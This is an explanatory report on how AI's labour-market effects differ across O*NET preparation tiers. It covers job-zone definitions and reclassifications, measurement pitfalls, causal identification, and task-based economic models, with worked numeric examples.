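# How the labour-market effects of AI differ between low-, middle- and high-preparation occupations

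## The question and the concepts it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change how many people an occupation employs, what it pays and which new kinds of job appear. These effects may depend on preparation, meaning the education, experience and training a person needs to do a job competently. Preparation ranges from a few days to most of a decade. If AI replaces workers in low-preparation occupations and makes workers in high-preparation occupations more productive, the earnings gap between them will widen. If it does the reverse, the gap will narrow.

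Economists have evidence and arguments for both. Marguerit (2025), in *Augmenting or Automating Labor?*, reports the widening pattern for the United States between 2015 and 2022. AI that substitutes for labour reduced employment, wages and new work in low-skilled occupations, while AI that enhances workers' output raised wages and fostered new work in high-skilled ones. Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, use a model of the medium run to predict nearly the opposite, that demand will shift towards occupations that need less education and pay less. The two results need not conflict, because Marguerit's data stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and the forecast concerns the period after that.

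### Occupations, tasks and expertise

An occupation is a named kind of job, such as accountant or janitor. According to its *Overview of BLS Statistics by Occupation*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts workers into occupations by the work they do and by their skills, education, training and credentials. A task is one piece of the work in an occupation. The usual American inventory of tasks is O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET version 30.2. O\*NET also groups occupations into "job zones" by the preparation they require, and most comparisons of low-, middle- and high-preparation occupations use that grouping or a similar one.

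Customer service representatives are an example from the low tier. O\*NET lists thirteen tasks for them, including answering product questions by telephone, keeping records of complaints, calculating charges and passing unresolved grievances to another department. Occupations in their zone usually require a high school diploma and a few days to a year of on-the-job training. The United States had about 2.8 million of these workers in 2024, and their median pay in 2025 was $44,770.

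Lawyers are a high-preparation occupation. *Lawyers*, a page on My Next Move, O\*NET's sister site for career seekers, gives the occupation the top education rating, four out of four. Its listed tasks include interpreting laws for clients and predicting the likely outcomes of cases from precedent. A longer list from West Virginia University (WVU) adds drafting contracts and wills, negotiating settlements and arguing before judges and juries. All lawyers need a professional degree, which by the Bureau of Labor Statistics's definition usually takes at least three years of full-time study beyond a bachelor's.

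Preparation matters for pay because it makes expertise scarce. Expertise here means the specific know-how that a task requires and that not every worker has. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, compare school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both prevent deadly collisions, but crossing guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days. A controller needs years of classroom training, then thousands of hours of apprenticeship, so an airport short of controllers could not use crossing guards instead.

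### Exposure, automation, augmentation and new work

An AI exposure score measures how much an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do or with what people use it for. The most common version comes from a rubric that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task counts as exposed if access to an AI system would let a worker finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. Researchers then combine the task scores into a score for the occupation. Mouchel and colleagues, who use the same threshold for current systems, stress that exposure does not measure displacement or adoption, or forecast wages. For example, a customer service representative's record-keeping may well be exposed, since software can write up a call. The employer might then have each representative take more calls or employ fewer representatives, but the exposure score would be the same either way.

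Those two directions are called automation and augmentation. Automation is the use of AI to do a task in place of a worker, as when a chatbot settles a billing query without a representative. Augmentation is the use of AI to raise what a worker produces while the worker still does the task, as when software suggests answers to a representative during a call. Both can also happen in a high-preparation occupation such as law. A small business might have a chatbot draw up a lease instead of hiring a lawyer, or its lawyer might use AI to search for precedents and then argue the case. Any link between automation and low preparation, or between augmentation and high preparation, would therefore be an empirical finding rather than a consequence of the definitions.

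Whether a use of AI counts as automation or augmentation depends on how finely one divides the work into tasks. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, tasks are notional and can be defined broadly or narrowly. Suppose AI writes the first draft of a contract and a lawyer revises it. This is automation if the task is "writing a first draft" but augmentation if the task is "preparing a contract", so two researchers can classify the same law firm differently without either making a mistake.

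Augmentation does not guarantee higher pay. If each worker produces more, the price of the product may fall, so pay could rise or fall. Automation displaces workers from a task, but it can also raise productivity and thereby increase demand for other work. The net effect on any tier therefore has to be measured.

New work means tasks or specialties that did not exist before, which researchers usually detect through new job titles. It differs from more work, which is a larger quantity of what people already do, as when a firm hires ten extra lawyers to write leases. Data science is an example of new work. Acemoglu and colleagues date the job title "data scientist" to 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. They contrast this with Amazon's warehouse jobs, which had new titles but used abilities that were already plentiful, so they paid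 less. According to Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, most current employment is in specialties that appeared after 1940. The share is smaller when counted from a later date. According to MIT's summary of another paper by the same four economists, 18% of US workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970.

### Why one average can mislead

In an invented example, an economy has ten million workers. AI cuts low-tier employment by 5%, leaves middle-tier employment unchanged and raises high-tier employment by 5%. Pay within each tier stays the same.

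| Tier | Workers before | Change | Workers after | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0 million | −5% | 3.8 million | $40,000 |
| Middle | 2.0 million | 0% | 2.0 million | $60,000 |
| High | 4.0 million | +5% | 4.2 million | $100,000 |
| All | 10.0 million | 0% | 10.0 million | $68,000 before, $69,200 after |

One tier has lost 200,000 jobs and another has gained 200,000, so anyone who looks only at total employment will conclude that AI had no effect. The average wage is misleading, because it rises by about 1.8% even though no job pays more than before. It rises only because the mix of jobs has changed.

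Small net effects in real data can hide large movements in the same way. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, followed American firms from 2010 to 2023. Within a firm, employment in highly paid, highly exposed occupations fell by about 3.1% relative to the least exposed occupations. But the firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in these highly paid, highly exposed occupations, so the occupations' share of all jobs rose slightly.

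### What earlier technology led economists to expect

Two ideas shaped expectations before generative AI. The older is skill-biased technological change, the thesis that computers raised the productivity of highly educated workers more than that of other workers. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes how economists used it to explain why American wage gaps widened during the computer revolution, which models with a single kind of labour could not do. A companion idea held that educated workers complement sophisticated equipment, while less educated workers often compete with it.

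The second idea is job polarisation. Conventional software follows explicit rules, so it could take over routine tasks, which a programmer can write down as a fixed series of steps. Many of these tasks belonged to clerks, bookkeepers and machine operators, who earned middling wages. Managers and professionals kept work that needed judgement, and cleaners and carers kept work that needed dexterity or a human presence. Employment therefore thinned out in the middle of the pay scale. Autor and colleagues find a similar shift in new work, which arose mainly in middle-paid production and clerical occupations between 1940 and 1980, and after 1980 mainly in highly paid professions and to a lesser extent in low-paid services.

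The low tier loses ground under the first history and is partly sheltered under the second. Some of this difference comes from how researchers rank occupations. Schmidt and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupational tasks going back to 1850. When they ranked occupations by education, they found that technology reduced the employment share of the less educated ones throughout the period. When they ranked them by income, the middle was the most exposed after 1980, with signs of the same pattern some decades earlier. Rankings by preparation, education and income overlap a good deal but are not identical, and studies of AI use all three.

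AI may break the pattern because it learns from examples and does not need the rules. It can therefore attempt tasks whose method nobody has managed to write down, such as calming an angry customer in writing or summarising a line of precedents. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues argue that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks, central to earlier research, no longer predicts what machines can do. They also find that the various exposure measures consistently show high exposure in high-wage jobs. AI now reaches the cognitive work that protected educated workers in the computer era.

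Researchers disagree about what this means for the tiers. The reversal that Schmidt and colleagues predict depends on AI automating cognitive tasks that require little prior experience, much as machines once took over manual tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement in many jobs, because an automatic system must be nearly flawless before anyone can leave it unsupervised, while a tool used by an expert need not be. This argument weakens as systems become more reliable. It also applies beyond the high tier, since the jobs they think AI could assist include electrical and custodial work as well as teaching and patent examination.

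### Correlation, cause and instrumental variables

Much of the evidence consists of correlations across occupations. Dominski and Lee (2025), whose results Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *AI Exposure Scores*, compared the periods around the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. They found that a ten-point increase in an occupation's exposure was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This does not show that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations are concentrated in offices, and anything else that hit office employers in those two years, such as costlier borrowing or a correction after overhiring, would produce the same correlation.

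A causal estimate, by contrast, compares employment in these occupations with what it would have been if AI had advanced less and nothing else had changed. This is difficult to estimate because firms do not adopt AI at random. Hampole and colleagues name two ways in which this distorts a simple comparison. Firms that find AI cheap to adopt may have had different growth prospects anyway, and developers may aim labour-saving tools at jobs where workers are in short supply. In the second case, demand for labour is already strong where the tools arrive, so a simple comparison can miss a real loss of jobs.

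One way around this is to use an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that makes some firms or occupations more exposed to AI than others for reasons unrelated to how they would otherwise have fared. Hampole and colleagues use the universities where firms usually recruit. For example, one bank might hire mostly from Boston University and a rival mostly from Wharton. If Boston University starts to produce more AI graduates, AI becomes cheaper for the first bank through no decision of its own.

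Suppose that firms with the lucky university ties end up with an AI share of staff 2 percentage points higher than other firms, and that their employment grows by 1 percentage point more. Dividing 1 by 2 gives the estimate that each extra point of AI staff raises growth by half a point. This estimate is valid only if the university ties affect growth solely through AI. If the same universities also began to produce better managers, the estimate would wrongly include the managers' effect on growth. Hampole and colleagues found effects of AI on firm growth about 30% larger with the instrument than without it, which is consistent with large, profitable, slow-growing firms adopting AI first.

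Marguerit's instrument is AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States, on the reasoning that progress there reflects the state of the technology and has little to do with American hiring. Schmidt and colleagues use breakthroughs in "upstream" fields, such as advances in information storage that later led to better computers.

Even a sound causal estimate of this kind usually measures the effect on exposed occupations relative to others. If AI raised pay by 1% in exposed occupations and by 3% in all others, the comparison would show a loss of 2 percentage points for exposed occupations, even though pay rose in both groups.

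### Between occupations and within them

The comparisons so far are between occupations. Other research compares workers within a single occupation, typically beginners with veterans. The term "low-skilled" can be confusing because it can refer to a customer service representative in one paper and a first-year lawyer in another. The lawyer is new to a high-preparation occupation, whereas the representative may have twenty years' experience in a low-preparation one.

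Experiments mostly provide evidence about gaps between workers in the same occupation. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review, novices tend to gain more than experts on simple tasks, while results are mixed on complex ones. These findings do not show that AI favours low-preparation occupations, because a tool could help new lawyers and new call-centre representatives perform closer to the level of their experienced colleagues without narrowing the gap between the two occupations.

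The two kinds of gap interact. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI assistant for aircraft mechanics that lets junior mechanics handle repairs once reserved for experienced ones. The juniors gain, and the veterans face new competition for that work. Employers might instead use such tools to do without beginners, in which case average pay in the occupation would rise simply because it no longer included its lowest-paid workers.

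## How O*NET job zones sort occupations by preparation

Before O\*NET, the Labor Department catalogued jobs in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which included a rating called Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP). SVP is the time a typical worker needs to learn a job well enough to perform it to an average standard. According to O\*NET OnLine's *Specific Vocational Preparation (SVP)*, this time includes vocational schooling, apprenticeships, employers' classes, on-the-job training and essential experience in other jobs. It excludes the time a fully qualified worker spends getting used to a new workplace. College counts only to the extent that it prepares students for a particular line of work, so a four-year degree adds less than four years. Ogletree, an American law firm that advises employers on visas, treats a bachelor's degree as two years of SVP.

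### From training time to job zones

The SVP scale has nine levels, from a short demonstration to more than ten years. *Procedures for O\*NET Job Zone Assignment* (Rivkin and Craven, 2021) describes how O\*NET's developers used the ratings to create the first job zones. For O\*NET 98, an early edition of the database, they mapped more than 12,000 classifications from the dictionary onto 1,122 broader occupational units, averaged the SVP ratings of the core classifications in each unit, and sorted the units into five zones by those averages. The table combines the zone definitions from the O\*NET Resource Center with the times that the SVP levels represent.

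| Original zone | Zone since 2026 | SVP range | Time to learn the job | Usual education | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-2 | Below 4.0 | Up to 3 months | Sometimes a high school diploma | Dishwashers, baristas |
| 2 | 1-2 | 4.0 to under 6.0 | Over 3 months, up to 1 year | High school diploma | Customer service representatives, security guards |
| 3 | 3 | 6.0 to under 7.0 | Over 1 year, up to 2 years | Vocational school or a two-year associate's degree | Electricians, medical assistants |
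| 4 | 4 | 7.0 to under 8.0 | Over 2 years, up to 4 years | Bachelor's degree | Database administrators, cost estimators |
| 5 | 5 | 8.0 and above | Over 4 years | Graduate or professional degree | Lawyers, veterinarians |

The times are only a rough guide, because the SVP levels cover unequal lengths of time. Level 5 spans six months and level 8 spans six years. Suppose one unit combined a level 5 job that takes nine months to learn with a level 8 job that takes seven years. Their average level is 6.5, which falls in Zone 3 and implies one to two years of training. Their average training time is almost four years, which belongs in Zone 4. The original zones were therefore better for ranking occupations than for estimating how long each takes to learn.

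### How analysts assign a zone

SVP ratings decided only the first round of assignments. Since O\*NET 5.0, the programme has surveyed workers in each occupation and experts on it, and analysts assign zones from the answers. The analysts are psychologists with master's degrees or doctorates who specialise in the study of work. Two of them independently assess each occupation in a seven-step procedure.

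They begin by reading the occupation's description and tasks. The second step, education, carries the most weight. The questionnaire offers twelve levels of education, which the procedure groups into five:

- less than a high school diploma points to Zone 1
- a high school diploma points to Zone 2
- a certificate, some college or an associate's degree points to Zone 3
- a bachelor's degree points to Zone 4
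- anything beyond a bachelor's degree points to Zone 5

Each analyst looks at the percentage of answers in each group and chooses an initial zone. If 80% of respondents say that a new employee needs a bachelor's degree, the choice is easy. If half say a bachelor's and half say an associate's, the analyst has to use judgement.

In the third step, the analysts look at related work experience and on-the-job training. They may raise an occupation's zone if it requires long experience or long training, and long experience is more likely to raise the zone when the education requirement is low.

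Next they compare the result with the occupation's earlier zone and flag any change for further review. This favours continuity, because an unchanged zone may not get that review. They also check the result against the Bureau of Labor Statistics's classification of education and training, which has eleven categories.

The fifth step is to check the zones against career ladders, where higher occupations should usually have higher zones than those below them. Rivkin and Craven's example is physical therapy, where therapists are in Zone 5, assistants in Zone 3 and aides in Zone 2. A study of AI and preparation would therefore divide the staff of a single clinic among the high, middle and low tiers. The sixth step is to compare similar occupations. University teachers of business, computer science and forestry, for instance, are all in Zone 5. Finally, the programme compares the two analysts'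 assignments, and a senior analyst settles any disagreement.

New occupations have no questionnaire answers yet, so analysts give them a preliminary zone. If the occupation split off from an older one, they start from the older one's zone. Otherwise, they start from Bureau of Labor Statistics data on entry requirements, and turn next to job advertisements. Among advertisements for security management specialists that specified a minimum education level, 88.2% asked for a bachelor's degree, 7.5% for an associate's and 4.3% for a master's. A survey-based zone replaces the preliminary one when the questionnaires come in.

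### The change from five levels to four

In February 2026 O\*NET merged its two lowest zones into one, Job Zone 1-2, and kept the other three. Rivkin and Gregory (2025), in *O\*NET Job Zones in Transition*, say the reason for the merger was the falling number of Zone 1 occupations, which they attribute to automation and rising skill requirements. According to Labor Department research cited in Ahluwalia Law's *O\*NET Job Zone Update* (2026), the number fell by more than 70% over two decades. Shortly before the merger, O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Job Zone* listed only 33 of the 923 rated occupations in Zone 1.

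These figures count occupations, not workers. The 33 occupations included dishwashers, fast-food cooks, farmworkers and maids. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which set out Eloundou and colleagues' exposure rubric, put 13.1 million workers in Zone 1. Part of the decline may also reflect changes in measurement, because O\*NET has redrawn its list of occupations several times. The merger is therefore weak evidence that jobs needing little preparation have disappeared, though it does show that few distinct occupations of this kind remain.

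The change makes little difference for a study that already grouped Zones 1 and 2, since the merged zone covers the same SVP range as the old pair. A study that reported Zone 1 separately is harder to compare with new work. For example, *GPTs are GPTs* found very low AI exposure in Zone 1, and the merged zone combines those jobs with bank tellers and customer service representatives.

O\*NET Resource Center's *Job Zone Reference* gives the merged zone the code "2", the same as the old Zone 2. Anyone who joins a 2024 data file to a 2026 file without adjusting for this will see Zone 1 disappear and Zone 2 grow. Recoding the old Zone 1 as 2 removes most of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because O\*NET Resource Center's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records new zone assignments for 325 occupations in the February release, and some of these may have come from outside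 the old Zones 1 and 2. A Labor Department notice, reproduced in AILA's *OFLC Issues Technical Release Notes for the OEWS Update* (2026), provides for occupations that moved from Zone 3 into Zone 1-2. Under the same notice, the department will keep the old Zones 1 and 2 separate when it sets wage levels for foreign workers.

Researchers have not all switched either. Of two studies from July 2026, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) plots the merged zone, while *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) still uses all five zones. A reader comparing them has to check what "the lowest zone" means in each.

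### Three tiers, counted or weighted

Researchers often group the zones into three tiers: low (Zones 1-2), middle (Zone 3) and high (Zones 4-5). On the SVP scale, the low tier covers up to a year of preparation, the middle tier covers only the second year, and the high tier runs from two years to more than ten, so it includes both database administrators and surgeons. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* separates Zones 4 and 5 and finds that exposure levels off or declines from one to the other, which a single high tier would hide. The middle tier is so narrow that a small change in what employers require can move an occupation out of it.

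A tier's average also depends on whether each occupation counts equally or in proportion to its number of workers. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that between 2025 and 2035 employment will fall by 7.3% for computer programmers and grow by 21.8% for computer and information research scientists. If the two occupations count equally, their average growth is about 7%. But there were 110,800 programmers and only 38,600 research scientists in 2025, so the projected loss of 8,100 programming jobs almost cancels the gain of 8,400 research jobs, and their combined employment grows by just 0.2%.

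Counting each occupation once describes the typical occupation and suits questions about how technology changes kinds of work. Questions about how many people gain or lose are better suited to weighting by employment, which describes the typical worker. Some publications mix the two. For Zone 1, *GPTs are GPTs* gives a typical income of $30,230, the unweighted median across occupations, next to a total of 13.1 million workers.

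Weighting is also difficult in practice because official statistics often use broader categories than O\*NET does. Rivkin and Craven report that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes education and training data for 790 occupational classifications, compared with O\*NET's 923. Where one official category covers several O\*NET occupations, a researcher must divide its workers among them or count them more than once. Singulariki's *Job Zone 1-2*, a web page that combines O\*NET and official pay data, lists the same median pay of $99,670 for power plant operators and biomass plant technicians, probably because both entries use the same official figure. Adding up employment totals assigned in this way would count the same workers twice.

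### Computer systems analysts: one reclassification

In May 2026 O\*NET moved computer systems analysts from Zone 3 to Zone 4, and so from the middle tier to the high tier. Its release notes give only a general reason, "evaluation of contributing data used to assign Job Zones". The notes for an earlier release, 28.1, record the same move, so the occupation must have returned to Zone 3 in between. Visaserve's *Computer Systems Analysts Move Back to Job Zone 4* also describes the latest change as a return.

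Systems analysts work in an occupation close to the boundary between needing an associate's degree and needing a bachelor's. Its classification has legal consequences because some American visas are reserved for jobs that normally require a bachelor's degree. According to the law blog Inside Business Immigration, immigration officials sometimes cited the Zone 3 rating as evidence that a systems analyst does not need a bachelor's degree.

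An example with invented numbers shows the effect on tier averages. Suppose the middle tier has 10 million workers with average pay of $60,000, the high tier has 20 million with average pay of $100,000, and an occupation with 500,000 workers and average pay of $90,000 moves from the middle tier to the high one.

| | Workers before | Workers after | Average pay before | Average pay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
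| Middle tier | 10.0 million | 9.5 million | $60,000 | $58,421 |
| High tier | 20.0 million | 20.5 million | $100,000 | $99,756 |

Average pay falls in both tiers because the middle tier loses a well-paid occupation and the high tier gains one that pays less than its others. Employment appears to drop by 5% in the middle tier and grow by 2.5% in the high tier. Nobody has changed jobs or taken a pay cut, but a researcher who used the old zones for the first year and the new zones for the second could mistake these changes for an effect of AI. Keeping every occupation in one zone throughout the period avoids this error. It does not settle which zone is right for the analysts, so a careful study would also test whether its results hold when the analysts are moved to the other zone.

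Such moves are not rare and go in both directions. Ogletree lists five from O\*NET's 2024 updates. Compliance officers rose from Zone 3 to Zone 4, while computer systems engineers and geographic information systems technologists fell from Zone 4 to Zone 3. Microbiologists and materials scientists fell from Zone 5 to Zone 4. These last two moves would change results by zone but not by tier, since both zones belong to the high tier.

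### Limits of the measure

The first limit is the weight the procedure gives to education. O\*NET's definition of Zone 3 uses electricians as an example, with three or four years of apprenticeship or several years of vocational training. Three or four years would put them in the Zone 4 range on the SVP scale, which counts apprenticeships in full, but they remain in Zone 3, the zone for schooling between a high school diploma and a bachelor's degree. Job zones therefore tend to rank skilled trades below office occupations that take no longer to learn.

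Actors are a more extreme case. O\*NET OnLine's *See All Occupations* puts them in Zone 1-2, the same zone as dishwashers. This reasonably describes formal entry requirements, since no law or custom requires actors to have a degree, but it is a poor guide to expertise, because few people can carry a leading role. The zones measure preparation, which often makes skill scarce, but talent and long practice can also make it scarce without any certificate.

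A zone also describes an occupation, not the people in it. The questionnaire asks what someone hired for the job would need, which may differ from what current workers have. A barista with a history degree still works in Zone 1-2. If AI reduced hiring of graduates in offices and more of them took jobs in cafés, the zones would not reflect this. Requirements can also vary between employers, but O\*NET assigns each occupation a single zone.

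Some job zone ratings are new and others are years old. Analysts classify or reclassify about 100 occupations a year, according to Rivkin and Craven, so a full round of 923 would take around nine years. The pace varies. Release 30.0 updated zone data for 78 occupations, and O\*NET Resource Center's *Appendix 4. O\*NET Database Release Notes* lists 168 for release 31.0 in August 2026. Researchers can check the age of each rating in O\*NET Resource Center's *Job Zones* file, which gives a date and a source for every occupation. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, add that O\*NET's data come from small survey samples, and they propose using online job advertisements as well.

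Technology itself can move an occupation between zones, which is a more serious problem for research on AI. Tong, Wu and Evans (2021), in *Low-Skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*, studied how the skills that jobs require change as technology takes over some of their tasks, and found the greatest pressure to acquire new skills in low-skilled occupations. Allwork.Space's *Lower Paid Workers Face Harshest Reskilling Pressure, Study Shows* (2025) reports that the pattern held whether skill was measured by pay, education or the complexity of the required abilities. Agriculture, construction, transport and material handling changed far more than management, finance or computing. Low-skilled occupations increasingly required capabilities once typical of higher-skilled work.

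Suppose AI takes over the simple half of a Zone 3 job, and employers start requiring a bachelor's degree for the rest. If the occupation grows and O\*NET moves it to Zone 4, a study that uses the new zones will count that growth in the high tier. If the occupation instead shrinks and keeps its old requirements, the loss will count in the middle tier. The high tier would then appear to do better partly because growing occupations had moved into it. Researchers can avoid this by using zones assigned before the technology arrived. For generative AI, that means using ratings from before late 2022, even though later ones describe current jobs better.

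### Other ways to define a skill tier

Many studies sort occupations by pay instead. Wages are easy to obtain and reflect scarcity, which job zones capture only in part. But wages also reflect danger, union bargaining and local shortages. Singulariki's list of the best-paid Zone 1-2 occupations includes first-line supervisors of police and detectives (median pay of $105,980) and electrical power-line installers ($92,560). The median occupation in this group pays $46,435. A study of wage tiers would place the supervisors and installers near the top, even though they are in the lowest job-zone group.

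*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* compares the two rankings by dividing occupations at the median salary and the median AI exposure, then showing how the resulting groups spread across the five zones. Zone 3 has the largest share of jobs that combine above-median pay with low exposure. Occupations with below-median pay and low exposure are concentrated in Zones 1, 2 and 3. The middle zone therefore contains many well-paid jobs as well as poorly paid ones, so a finding about "middle-skill" work may concern quite different people depending on which ranking is used.

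Sorting occupations by pay has a further drawback when wages are also the outcome. If AI lowers an occupation's pay enough to move it from the middle wage group to the bottom one, the effect under study has changed the makeup of both groups. Using wage groups fixed before the study period avoids most of this problem, as does using job zones from before the period.

Researchers can also rank occupations by their workers' education, for example by the share with a bachelor's degree. These data come from household surveys and can go back further than O\*NET. However, they describe the workers rather than the job's requirements. If more graduates become baristas, the occupation rises in the ranking even though the job is no harder to learn. The ranking is therefore more useful for studying what happens to graduates than for studying what happens to jobs that require a degree.

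On-the-job training alone is a poor way to rank occupations by preparation. In the table that Rivkin and Craven use for new occupations, "no on-the-job training" corresponds to both Zone 1 and Zone 5, since some jobs need no training and others expect people to arrive fully trained. *GPTs are GPTs* also groups occupations by on-the-job training, and typical income differs little between those with moderate-term training ($46,880) and those with long-term training ($48,925).

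Germany builds a skill level into its official occupational codes. The fifth digit of its 2010 classification places each occupation at one of four requirement levels:

- unskilled and semi-skilled tasks, done by helpers and assistants
- skilled tasks
- complex tasks, done by specialists
- highly complex tasks, done by experts

English-language research often calls workers at the second German level "professionals", which can mislead American readers, who associate the word with lawyers and doctors. The German levels do not correspond one to one with job zones because they are based on the complexity of the work rather than the schooling and time needed to prepare for it.

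Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024), in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, ranked German workers by both requirement level and wage, using records of about 3 million people from 2012 to 2019. They measured exposure to robots, software and AI by comparing patents with job descriptions. Under both rankings, exposure to robots fell and exposure to AI rose as wages or job complexity increased. When workers were ranked by wage, exposure to software was highest in the middle, as the theory of job polarisation predicts. When they were ranked by requirement level, it was highest among the least skilled and fell as the work became more complex. Both comparisons used the same workers and exposure scores, so the difference in the software results came only from the choice of ranking.

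## Theory: why AI can raise pay in one skill tier and cut it in another

Economists use task models to infer effects on pay from exposure scores, such as those for German workers. These models represent an occupation as a set of tasks and show what happens to its workers when a machine takes over some of them.

### Displacement, lower costs and new tasks

If a law firm uses AI to draft leases, each lease takes less of a lawyer's time, so the firm needs fewer lawyers to produce the same number, an effect called displacement. Leases also become cheaper to produce, and if the firm lowers its price, landlords who used to copy a template may pay the firm for a lease instead. The firm may also need lawyers for new work, such as checking AI-drafted contracts for invented clauses. Economists call this last effect reinstatement, because it restores demand for labour. According to *Some Simple Economics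 of AGI* (2026), whether automation raises or lowers overall wages depends on the relative pace of displacement and reinstatement.

*The rise of generative AI* (Auer, Köpfer and Švéda, 2024), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), summarises research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the United States since the Second World War. They found that automation displaced workers, but new tasks roughly counterbalanced the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that this balance is not automatic and depends on the supply of new skills, demographics and labour market institutions.

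Reinstatement does not necessarily help the tier that lost the work. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that new expertise typically benefits different people from those whose expertise has just become obsolete. Displaced factory workers, for example, rarely became computer programmers. If AI removes call-centre work and creates jobs for auditors of AI systems, total demand for labour may recover while demand in the low tier does not.

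### A worked example of the demand effect

The effect of lower costs is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose AI takes over a share *a* of an occupation's labour at no cost, wages stay the same, and the price of what the occupation produces falls in step with its labour cost. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Then:

- each unit of output needs only (1 − *a*) times as much labour as before
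- the price falls to (1 − *a*) times its old level
- customers buy (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) times as much
- employment, which is labour per unit times units sold, changes by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(1 − *e*)

The table applies this to an occupation with 1,000 workers in which AI takes over 30% of the labour.

| Demand elasticity | Labour per unit | Units sold | Workers afterwards | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
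| 0.5 | −30% | +20% | 837 | −16% |
| 1.0 | −30% | +43% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1.5 | −30% | +71% | 1,195 | +20% |

The technology is the same in all three rows, and only the customers differ. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the Substack newsletter aleximas, gives an extreme case. Ten workers each make one calculator a day, then each becomes able to make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs. In the formula, this is *a* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.

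Elasticity of demand depends on the product, not on the workers' schooling. Lawyers, for example, both write wills and advise businesses. Most people need only one will, however cheap wills become, but many small businesses that now go without legal advice might buy it at a lower price. A difference in elasticity could therefore favour either tier, and the theory does not imply that demand is more elastic for the output of high-preparation occupations.

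The assumption that AI is free matters a great deal. If AI instead costs half as much as the labour it replaces, labour per unit still falls by 30%, but the price falls by only 15%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by about 28% and employment falls by about 11%, whereas free AI would have raised employment by 20%. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above about 2.2. Economists call technology that replaces workers without saving much money "so-so" automation. In *Expertise*, a set of lecture slides, Autor and Thompson (2026) say that automation may raise wages through higher productivity, except when it is so-so.

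Schmidt and colleagues' model includes the cost of technology. They set the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output at 1.34, a value that would raise employment by about 13% in the example with free AI. But they also infer from past employment changes that firms readily replace labour with technology. When the technology for a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 4.6% more of it per worker. Replacement therefore lowers employment by more than the growth in demand raises it, so employment falls when a technology improves evenly across all of a job's tasks.

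The formula also fails as *a* approaches 1. With an elasticity above 1, it implies that employment grows faster and faster as AI takes over more of the job, but an occupation with no human tasks left has no workers. A tier can therefore gain from AI for years before it starts to lose.

### Why it helps to have exposure in only a few tasks

So far the example has treated all of an occupation's labour as alike. In the model Schmidt and colleagues use, both the average exposure and its spread across tasks matter. For example, two jobs might each have ten equally important tasks. In the first, technology improves by 20% for every task. In the second, it improves by 100% for two tasks and not at all for the other eight. Average exposure is 20% in both jobs, but its variance across tasks, the model's measure of concentration, is zero in the first and 0.16 in the second.

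The worker in the second job can stop doing the two exposed tasks and spend the time on the other eight, where human labour is as valuable as before. The worker in the first job has no such refuge. Leaving aside effects from the industry and the wider economy, the model's equation has this form:

employment growth ≈ −*A* × average exposure + *B* × concentration

*A* is positive as long as firms replace labour faster than demand grows, as in the estimates above. *B* is always positive and is larger when workers can more easily shift their time between tasks. Schmidt and colleagues give automatic telephone exchanges as an example of broad exposure, because the exchanges took over nearly everything an operator did. Their example of narrow exposure is a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who would hardly be worse off for losing that task.

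They test the equation on American censuses from 1850 onwards. Occupations with average exposure one standard deviation higher had employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over the following decade. Among occupations with the same average exposure, those with concentration one standard deviation higher had growth 6 to 7 points higher. This second result is less secure, because the estimate falls sharply and loses precision when they control for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation involved. Part of the apparent benefit of concentration may therefore be a difference between manual and cognitive jobs.

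The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion with their "O-ring" model, which aleximas explains. The model is named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and it treats the value of a job's output as the qualities of all its tasks multiplied together. A worker with eight hours and four tasks spends two hours on each. If quality equals hours spent, output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three, which raises their combined quality from 8 to about 19. Total output then rises as long as the machine does its task more than about 42% as well as the worker did. The gain from focus is large because the qualities are multiplied. If they were added, poor work on one task would not reduce the value of the others, and extra time on the rest would be worth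 less.

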